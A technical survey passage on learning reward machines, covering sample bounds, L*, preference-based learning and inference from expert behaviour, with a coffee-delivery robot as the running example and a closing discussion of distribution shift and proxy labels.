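The bound holds for any policy because errors in the estimated movements add up step by step, each multiplied by the probability that the policy reaches that square and by the maximum return G. A reward machine's mistakes depend on the order of events over a whole episode, and data that cover every square may not cover every sequence. For example, the agent may often step on decorations, but rarely in an episode that ends in a delivery. Lin and Zhang do not face this problem because the planner receives the reward function. Their second algorithm, which learns while it collects reward, also assumes a known reward machine. The leading term of its regret does not grow with the number of machine states.

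### Learners for regular decision processes

Some algorithms learn the hidden automaton and a good policy together, with a finite bound on the amount of experience they need. They apply to *regular decision processes*, in which the probabilities of the next observation and reward depend on the history only through the state of a finite automaton. The delivery task is a regular decision process.

Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, gave the first such algorithm. Their agent picks actions uniformly at random and ends each episode with a small probability at every step, without using anything it has learned. If it knows an upper limit on the number of automaton states, the stopping probability stays fixed and the episodes are independent draws from one distribution. The agent learns an automaton with probabilities attached to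 its transitions, computes a policy from it and hands the policy to a second agent to execute. The policies improve as data accumulate.

The amount of experience needed is polynomial in the usual quantities and in three others. *Reachability* is the probability that random actions reach the least likely automaton state within n steps, where n is the number of states. *Distinguishability* measures how much two states differ in the probability of some future trace. The *degree of determinism* is the smallest non-zero probability of any observation. In one example, an agent crosses a grid two cells wide while avoiding an enemy in each column, and the enemies' habits change every time the agent bumps into one. Reachability there is 1/2 however long the grid is, so random exploration works well.

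Ronca and De Giacomo prove that every algorithm needs all of these parameters, assuming that learning parity functions from noisy examples, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. A polynomial bound can still be very large. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, which makes a reward lose 5 percent of its value per step, the bound for a known number of states contains the factor (1−γ)^(−6), or 64 million. If the number of states is unknown, the factor becomes (1−γ)^(−30), or about 10^39.

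The decoration problem returns with distinguishability. Only futures in which the agent brings coffee to the office can separate *start* from *failed*. If random actions seldom lead to such a future, the states look almost alike, and the learner needs many episodes to tell them apart. In *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024) study this difficulty in a maze with a long corridor. The agent has to remember a signal at the entrance that shows whether the goal is to the left or the right at the far end. If the agent acts at random in the middle of the corridor, six steps from the entrance, the single future trace that best reveals the signal has a probability of only 0.5^6, or 1.6 percent. This probability halves with every further step.

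Deb and colleagues compare sets of traces instead of single traces. The set of all futures in which the agent sees the entrance signal again has probability close to 1 in long episodes, whichever path the agent takes. For the delivery task, the corresponding set would be all futures containing the output "done", which are possible from *start* and impossible from *failed*. On a small version of the maze, their learner found an 18-state automaton and a policy with an average reward of 4.0. FlexFringe, an established program, found a 29-state automaton and a policy that earned no reward.

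The learner works from a fixed record, and its sample bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest combination of time step, state, action and observation in the data. If the informative combination of a broken decoration and a delivery occurs in 1 episode in 1,000, its rarity alone multiplies the bound by at least 1,000. The bound also requires the data to cover the best policy, again with a finite concentrability coefficient.

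An agent can also use its partial knowledge to explore without losing the guarantee. Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022), in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, divide the states of the growing automaton into *safe* ones, which the learner has already identified, and *candidates*, which may turn out to be new states or copies of safe ones. The agent follows a planned policy while it is in safe states. Once it reaches a candidate, it chooses actions uniformly at random until the episode ends. Because the future from a given state depends only on that state and the actions that follow, the traces that start at a candidate have the same distribution whichever policy led there, so the learner can compare traces collected under different policies. When a candidate becomes safe, the learner stops updating that state's statistics, so later changes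 of policy cannot distort them.

Ronca and colleagues compared this agent with one that always explores at random. In a game where every failure sends the player back to the start, the guided agent did better, because random play seldom gets far. On a grid where the agent's position is sometimes invisible, the guided agent behaved optimally after about 500,000 episodes. It did poorly on four problems from earlier work and failed to converge on the harder versions of two of them. They attribute this to states that are hard to distinguish.

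All of this becomes much easier if the agent can see the machine's current state. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) assumes that it can. The paper's algorithm, QR-Max, learns how the environment moves separately from how the machine changes state, so it does not have to relearn the grid for every machine state. With 108 squares, four actions and four machine states, it has to estimate 432 combinations of square and action, compared with 1,728 for a learner that treats each pair of square and machine state as a separate situation. Because the machine is deterministic, its response to a given square in a given state needs only one observation, which adds at most 432 observations. QR-Max also assigns the highest possible value to anything it has not yet tried, so the agent has a reason to carry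 coffee across the mail square at least once.

In experiments on five maps with seven reward machines each, QR-Max needed a tenth to a hundredth as much experience as the methods it was compared with. When the agent can see the reward machine's state, it knows as soon as it steps on a decoration that it has entered a new state, without having to deliver coffee to find out. When the state is hidden, the agent has to infer it from its traces, a problem Trapasso and colleagues leave to future work.

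## Recovering the task itself: when a learned machine is the right one

Whether a learned machine is the right one depends on the standard we use. An agent can earn the full reward with a machine that describes the task incorrectly, and a machine that predicts almost perfectly can still cause the agent to cross a decoration on every trip.

### Four standards of correctness

A user who calls a learned machine correct might mean any of four things.

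1. It makes few errors on traces from one distribution.
2. It agrees with the target on every trace that the environment allows.
3. It leads to the same optimal policy as the target.
4. It rewards what the designer wanted.

The Occam theorem gives only a low error rate on one distribution. Agreement on every possible trace is stronger because it means zero error under every policy, but it still does not make the machine unique. Xu and colleagues note that several reward machines can encode the same reward function, since they may differ on event sequences that the environment does not allow. For example, in an office without decorations, an automaton with no decoration rule is as good as the target.

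Two machines can also differ on possible traces and still lead to the same behaviour. Suppose that no decoration lies on the way to the coffee machine and that the agent prefers earlier rewards. The automaton in which breaking a decoration only spills the coffee then has the same best route as the target, because a spill would force the agent to make a second trip. It incorrectly models what happens after a decoration breaks, but an agent that follows the best route never breaks one.

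The first three standards compare the learned machine with the target, which is whatever produces the labels. Even a perfect copy of the target is the wrong machine if the labels do not match what the designer wanted.

### When few errors mean none

A low error can guarantee that two automata match exactly if every difference between them shows up often enough. If two automata with n states each behave differently, they must disagree on some sequence of at most 2n−2 events.

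To see why, we put the 2n states of both automata in one list and sort them into two groups by output. In each round, we then split every group in which some event leads two members to different groups. If a round creates no new group, no later round will either. The process starts with two groups and cannot end with more than 2n, so it stops after at most 2n−2 rounds. Two states separated in round j give different outputs after some sequence of j events. If the two start states are never separated, the automata behave identically.

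For four states the limit is six events. Suppose every six-event sequence is equally likely. There are 5^6 = 15,625 of them, so a four-state automaton that differs from the target at all has an error of at least 1/15,625. (Every episode begins with the task undone, so we can assume that the two automata agree before the first event.) Putting ε = 5^(−6) into the counting bound gives

m ≥ (30.50 + 4.61) · 15,625 ≈ 548,000 episodes,

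compared with 703 for an error of 0.05. With this many episodes, the learner's automaton is identical to the target with probability at least 0.99.

Counting automata is wasteful here, because the learner can simply wait until it has seen all 15,625 sequences. By the union bound, this takes at most

15,625 · ( ln 15,625 + ln 100 ) ≈ 223,000 episodes

with probability 0.99, and afterwards only the target's behaviour fits.

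Some targets require this much data. Consider an automaton that counts consecutive mail events, resets to zero after any other event, and outputs "done" when the count reaches three. After that, a fourth mail in a row could either set the count to zero or count as the first of a new run. These two versions differ in one entry of the table. One outputs "done" after 3, 7 and 11 mails in a row, the other after 3, 6 and 9. Among six-event sequences, their outputs differ only on six mails in a row. A learner that has never seen that sequence cannot determine which version is the target, and the chance of missing it stays above 1 percent until about 72,000 episodes. The worst-case requirement for exact recovery is therefore between 72,000 and 223,000 episodes.

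The delivery automaton is easier to identify. Changing one of its 20 transitions gives 60 variants. In the closest one, a decoration causes permanent failure before the agent has coffee, but only a spill afterwards. This variant is wrong on 176 of the 15,625 sequences, or 1.1 percent, and the chance that it fits 703 random traces is about 1 in 2,900. But a user who does not know the target cannot tell whether the task resembles the delivery task or the mail counter.

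The number of episodes needed for certainty also rises exponentially with the number of states. For eight states the limit is 14 events, and seeing every sequence takes about 166 billion episodes, compared with 1,867 for an error of 0.05. These figures assume equally likely events. If the agent's policy never produces some sequence, no number of episodes reveals what the target does with it.

### Forty informative traces

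Most of the 223,000 episodes are redundant. For each state of the delivery automaton, the table below lists one short sequence that reaches it, along with the output in that state, after one more event, and after two.

| Sequence so far | Output now | Output after office | Output after coffee, office |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | not done | not done | done |
| coffee | not done | done | done |
| coffee, office | done | done | done |
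| decoration | not done | not done | not done |

No two rows are the same, so every consistent automaton needs at least four states. Extending each of the four sequences by each of the five events, and following each extension once with "office" and once with "coffee, office", gives at most 40 traces, none longer than five events. The outputs of each extended sequence match exactly one row, so a four-state automaton must send that sequence to the row's state, which determines all 20 transitions. A learner that returns a minimal consistent automaton will therefore find the target from these traces.

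Such a set is a *characteristic sample*, an idea from Gold's 1978 work. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) describes a polynomial-time learner that returns a consistent automaton for any sample, and one equivalent to the target whenever the sample contains the characteristic one, even if it also contains other correctly labelled traces. José Oncina and Pedro García's state-merging algorithm RPNI, from 1992, has the same property. Without a characteristic sample, RPNI may return an automaton that is too large, although *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) reports that its results are often small in practice. These guarantees are compatible with the hardness results, which concern samples that lack the informative traces.

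*Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (2016) proves that every minimal machine with an output at each state has a characteristic sample, whose size grows at most in proportion to the number of inputs and the square of the number of states. A machine with eight states would therefore need a few hundred traces.

These traces are hard to get without knowing the target. If all five events are equally likely, a random sample needs about 19,400 episodes to contain all 40 with probability 0.99. An agent that already avoids decorations may never produce "decoration, coffee, office", which separates the start state from the failed one. The learner also cannot tell from the data that its sample is characteristic. The delivery automaton is the only four-state automaton consistent with the 40 traces, but a task with a fifth state could have produced the same labels.

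### Asking instead of waiting

A learner that can choose its sequences can build the table itself. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) does this with two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the learner asks for the outcome of one sequence. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a sequence on which the automaton is wrong.

L* keeps a table like the one above and extends it until two conditions hold. First, every listed sequence, extended by one event, must have the same row as some listed sequence. Second, if two listed sequences have equal rows, their extensions by the same event must also have equal rows. Each distinct row then becomes a state.

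In the delivery task, L* first queries the empty sequence and the five single events. None of them completes the task, so it proposes a one-state automaton that always outputs "not done". Suppose the teacher replies with "coffee, office". L* adds this sequence and its prefix to the table. Because "office" has different effects at the start and after coffee, it also adds a column for "office". The table now has three different rows, but "decoration" has the same row as the start, so the second proposal is the three-state automaton in which a decoration only spills the coffee. If the teacher replies with "decoration, coffee, office", L* adds the last column, and its third proposal is the target. The final table requires the outcomes of 81 different sequences.

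The membership queries are easy to answer if the agent can carry out the sequences, though many of them mean breaking a decoration on purpose. Nobody can answer an equivalence query by trial, because it concerns infinitely many sequences. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, suggests replacing it with a random test. The learner draws labelled sequences and accepts its proposal if it fits them all. To keep the total failure probability below δ, the k-th test needs

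( ln(1/δ) + k·ln 2 ) / ε

sequences. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the first four tests take 106, 120, 134 and 148 episodes. L* never makes more than n proposals for a target with n states, so 508 random episodes are enough, in addition to the chosen sequences.

With true equivalence queries, L* achieves what Angluin calls exact identification, meaning that it stops and outputs the target. Random tests weaken this to *pac-identification*, which allows an error of up to ε and a probability of up to δ of exceeding it. Suppose that only 1 test episode in 1,000 contains a broken decoration followed by coffee and the office. The spilled-coffee automaton then has an 89 percent chance of passing its test of 120 episodes, in which case L* stops. A single membership query about "decoration, coffee, office" would reveal the mistake, but nothing in the table leads L* to make that query.

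Angluin gives an example in which exact identification is much harder than pac-identification. The target is one secret string of n bits, and the learner may only propose strings. Exact identification can take 2^n − 1 proposals, which is over a million for 20 bits. The number of random examples needed for pac-identification grows only linearly with n. If the secret string is not in the sample, the learner may name any string it has not seen. This answer is almost certainly wrong, but it misclassifies only the secret string and the named one, both of which are probably rare.

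A user who knows the number of states can avoid the problem. Once the table has four different rows and meets both conditions, only one four-state automaton fits it, and the learner does not need a final test.

### Learning a reward machine from preferences

People often find it easier to compare two attempts than to score one. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) adapts L* to such comparisons. In its algorithm, REMAP, the teacher reports which of two event sequences it prefers, or that it values them equally.

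REMAP fills its table with unknowns instead of values, because a comparison does not reveal an outcome. When the teacher rates two sequences as equal, the algorithm merges their unknowns. There are only a few possible outputs, so only a few unknowns remain, and the learner can compare rows as L* does. A constraint solver then picks values that respect all the recorded preferences. If the proposed machine is wrong, the teacher returns a sequence and its correct value. Each reply either reveals a new value or forces the learner to add a state, so the number of proposals is at most the number of states plus the number of outputs, minus one. For the delivery task this is five. With random tests of the same sizes as before, 670 test episodes would be enough.

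Hsiung and colleagues prove that with exact equivalence queries, REMAP always returns the smallest correct machine. With random tests, they prove "PAC-identification" of the minimal automaton. The term means the same as in Angluin's paper and covers only the first of the four standards, so this result does not guarantee that REMAP finds the minimal automaton.

Their experiments measure how often the learner does better than the guarantee. They ran the version with random tests 100 times on each of 14 tasks, four from an office grid and ten from a grid modelled on Minecraft. Each test sequence had a random length, averaging five, and consisted of uniformly random events. As the number of sequences per test increased, the share of runs that recovered the true machine rose to 1 on all 14 tasks, and the regret fell to 0. To measure regret, they trained policies on the true and learned machines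 and compared their average rewards.

A run counted as exact recovery if the learned machine correctly classified every sequence in a test set. The set contained additional random sequences and sequences that followed the true machine's transitions from its start state to each of its other states. It had about 35,000 sequences for the smaller tasks and up to 24.6 million for the larger ones. A perfect score is good evidence, but not proof, that the two machines are identical. A user who does not know the true machine cannot build such a test set.

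The preferences also came from a program that always answered correctly and consistently. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences, which people would probably give, to future work. With exact equivalence queries, the number of comparisons for N sequences closely followed 0.21·N·ln N. At this rate, a learner would need about 1,450 comparisons for 1,000 sequences, whereas L* would ask for 1,000 outcomes.

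### Recovering a machine from an expert's behaviour

Sometimes an observer can watch an expert perform a task but cannot see the rewards. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) ask what such an observer can infer. For each square and each sequence of events that can lead there, the observer knows how likely the expert is to take each action. The expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so it acts uniformly at random when its actions make no difference.

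If the expert acts differently on the same square after two different histories, the histories must have led to different machine states. The learner collects all such pairs of histories and uses a satisfiability solver to find the smallest machine that separates them. It then computes rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

Shehab and colleagues call two machines *policy-equivalent* if their optimal policies give the same action probabilities on every square after every possible history. The observer cannot hope to learn more than this. They prove that the learner recovers the true machine up to policy equivalence if it knows the expert's behaviour for all histories of up to

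S · u²

events, where S is the number of squares and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states.

The proof runs the true machine, the learned machine and the environment side by side. Together they have at most S·u² combined states, so any longer history visits some combination twice. Cutting out the part between the two visits does not change where the history ends. Anything that can be learned about the learned machine from a long history can therefore be learned from a shorter one. For four-state machines on the 108-square office grid, the limit is 1,728 events. The same argument applies to rewards. If two four-state machines disagree on any possible trace there, they disagree on a trace of at most 1,728 events. Xu and colleagues' convergence proof could use this limit in place of one that exceeds 10^33.

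In practice, much shorter histories may be enough. One experiment used a robot that patrols four rooms in order on a grid of 16 squares. The formula gives 256 events, but histories of six events left only six solutions, which differed only in how they named the three states other than the start. Adding a hallway between the rooms raised the necessary length to nine events, because it takes more events to reach every state.

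Even short histories can require many recorded episodes, because there can be thousands of different histories of six events and the observer has to know the expert's action probabilities after each. Shehab and colleagues also estimate these probabilities from recorded behaviour, and conclude that two histories lead to different states only if the difference between the estimates is statistically clear. Suppose the expert turns left half the time after one history and 70 percent of the time after another, and otherwise goes right. With four possible actions and a 1 percent limit on the chance of a mistake, their rule requires 397 visits to the same square after each history.

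The researchers tested this version on a simulated robot arm that had to touch three targets in order. Even with a million recorded trajectories, between 1.4 and 1.9 percent of the accepted pairs were wrong, and no machine satisfied all the pairs. A solver that violates as few pairs as possible found two different machines. The learner found the same two when the researchers removed the wrong pairs, so the remaining ambiguity came from the limits of the data, not from the wrong pairs.

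Policy-equivalent machines can differ in ways that matter to a designer. In a block-stacking task, the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step after it has built two stacks in the right order. If it passes through a forbidden arrangement on the way, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions don't affect its reward, so the expert acts at random. The true machine has four states, but the learner found a three-state machine that explained the behaviour equally well. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four states, more than 1,000 machines fitted the same data.

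The delivery task would have the same problem if it gave a reward of 1 at every step after a delivery. The expert would wander at random in both *done* and *failed*, so a three-state machine that merges the two and gives the whole reward on delivery would lead to the same behaviour. An agent could safely plan with this machine, but a person could not tell from its state whether an episode had ended well.

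### Learning the events as well

All these methods assume that the learner already knows which squares count as coffee or office. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops this assumption. Its learner sees only the squares the expert visits and how the expert acts after each sequence of squares. It must infer both the machine and the event that each square produces. The sufficient length is again S·u². On the 16-square patrol task, histories of nine steps left 36 solutions. All 36 were the true answer under different names, because there are six ways to name the machine states and six to name the events.

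The number of comparisons is much larger than before, because many sequences of squares produce the same sequence of events. At nine steps, 414 million pairs of histories had to lead to different states, and they took up almost 25 gigabytes. To reduce this number, the learner can start with shorter histories and choose which longer ones to examine. It looks for pairs of histories that about half of the remaining candidate machines send to the same state. If the expert's behaviour differs after the two histories, about half of the candidates drop out.

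In the patrol task, this method started from 1,152 candidates at six steps and examined 250 pairs at each further step. By 13 steps, 96.6 percent of 30 trials had reached the correct set of solutions, with only 292,000 pairs in memory. When the learner picked pairs at random, an average of 378 candidates remained. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation, not a finished tool, because it assumes a small discrete environment and exact knowledge of an optimal expert's behaviour.

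### Traces that occur only after deployment

A learner can meet the first three standards in its training environment and still fail in another. Suppose the coffee machine stands in the training office's only entrance corridor. Every agent passes the machine before reaching the office, so the event *office* never comes before the event *coffee*. The three-state automaton with a decoration rule but no coffee rule then agrees with the four-state target on every trace possible in that environment.

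Its error is zero under every policy in that building, and it leads to the same optimal routes. A learner that prefers fewer states will therefore never choose the target, however many episodes it collects. If the company then moves the agent to a building with a second entrance, the agent takes the shortest route to the office and arrives without coffee. The ratio C that compares new traces with recorded ones is then infinite, so the regret bound places no limit on the regret.

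Someone who knows the task can easily supply the missing information, such as whether reaching the office without coffee counts as a delivery, even if no agent can do that in the training building. A designer can also train the agent on several floor plans, so that more traces are possible in at least one of them.

### Labels that record a proxy

Suppose instead that the designer wants the coffee delivered without broken decorations, but the labels come from the person in the office, who presses a button when the coffee arrives and cannot see the corridor. The agent's detectors record every broken decoration, so the events are complete and correct, but the labels do not depend on whether decorations break. The labels follow a three-state automaton that has the coffee rule and no decoration rule.

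That automaton is now the target, and more data only increases the learner's confidence in it. L* would recover it exactly, since every button response matches it. REMAP would learn the same machine if it queried the person in the office to compare two deliveries, because a delivery over a broken decoration looks as good from the desk as any other. Counting disagreements does not help either, because there are no random mistakes to find. When the agent takes a shortcut across a decoration, the button response matches the machine's prediction, so no counterexample ever appears.

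The designer could discover the problem only with information from outside the labels, such as by watching some episodes or reading the learned machine. The machine's table has only three rows and five columns, so the designer could quickly see that the entry for *has coffee* and decoration is *has coffee*, which means the machine allows the agent to break decorations.
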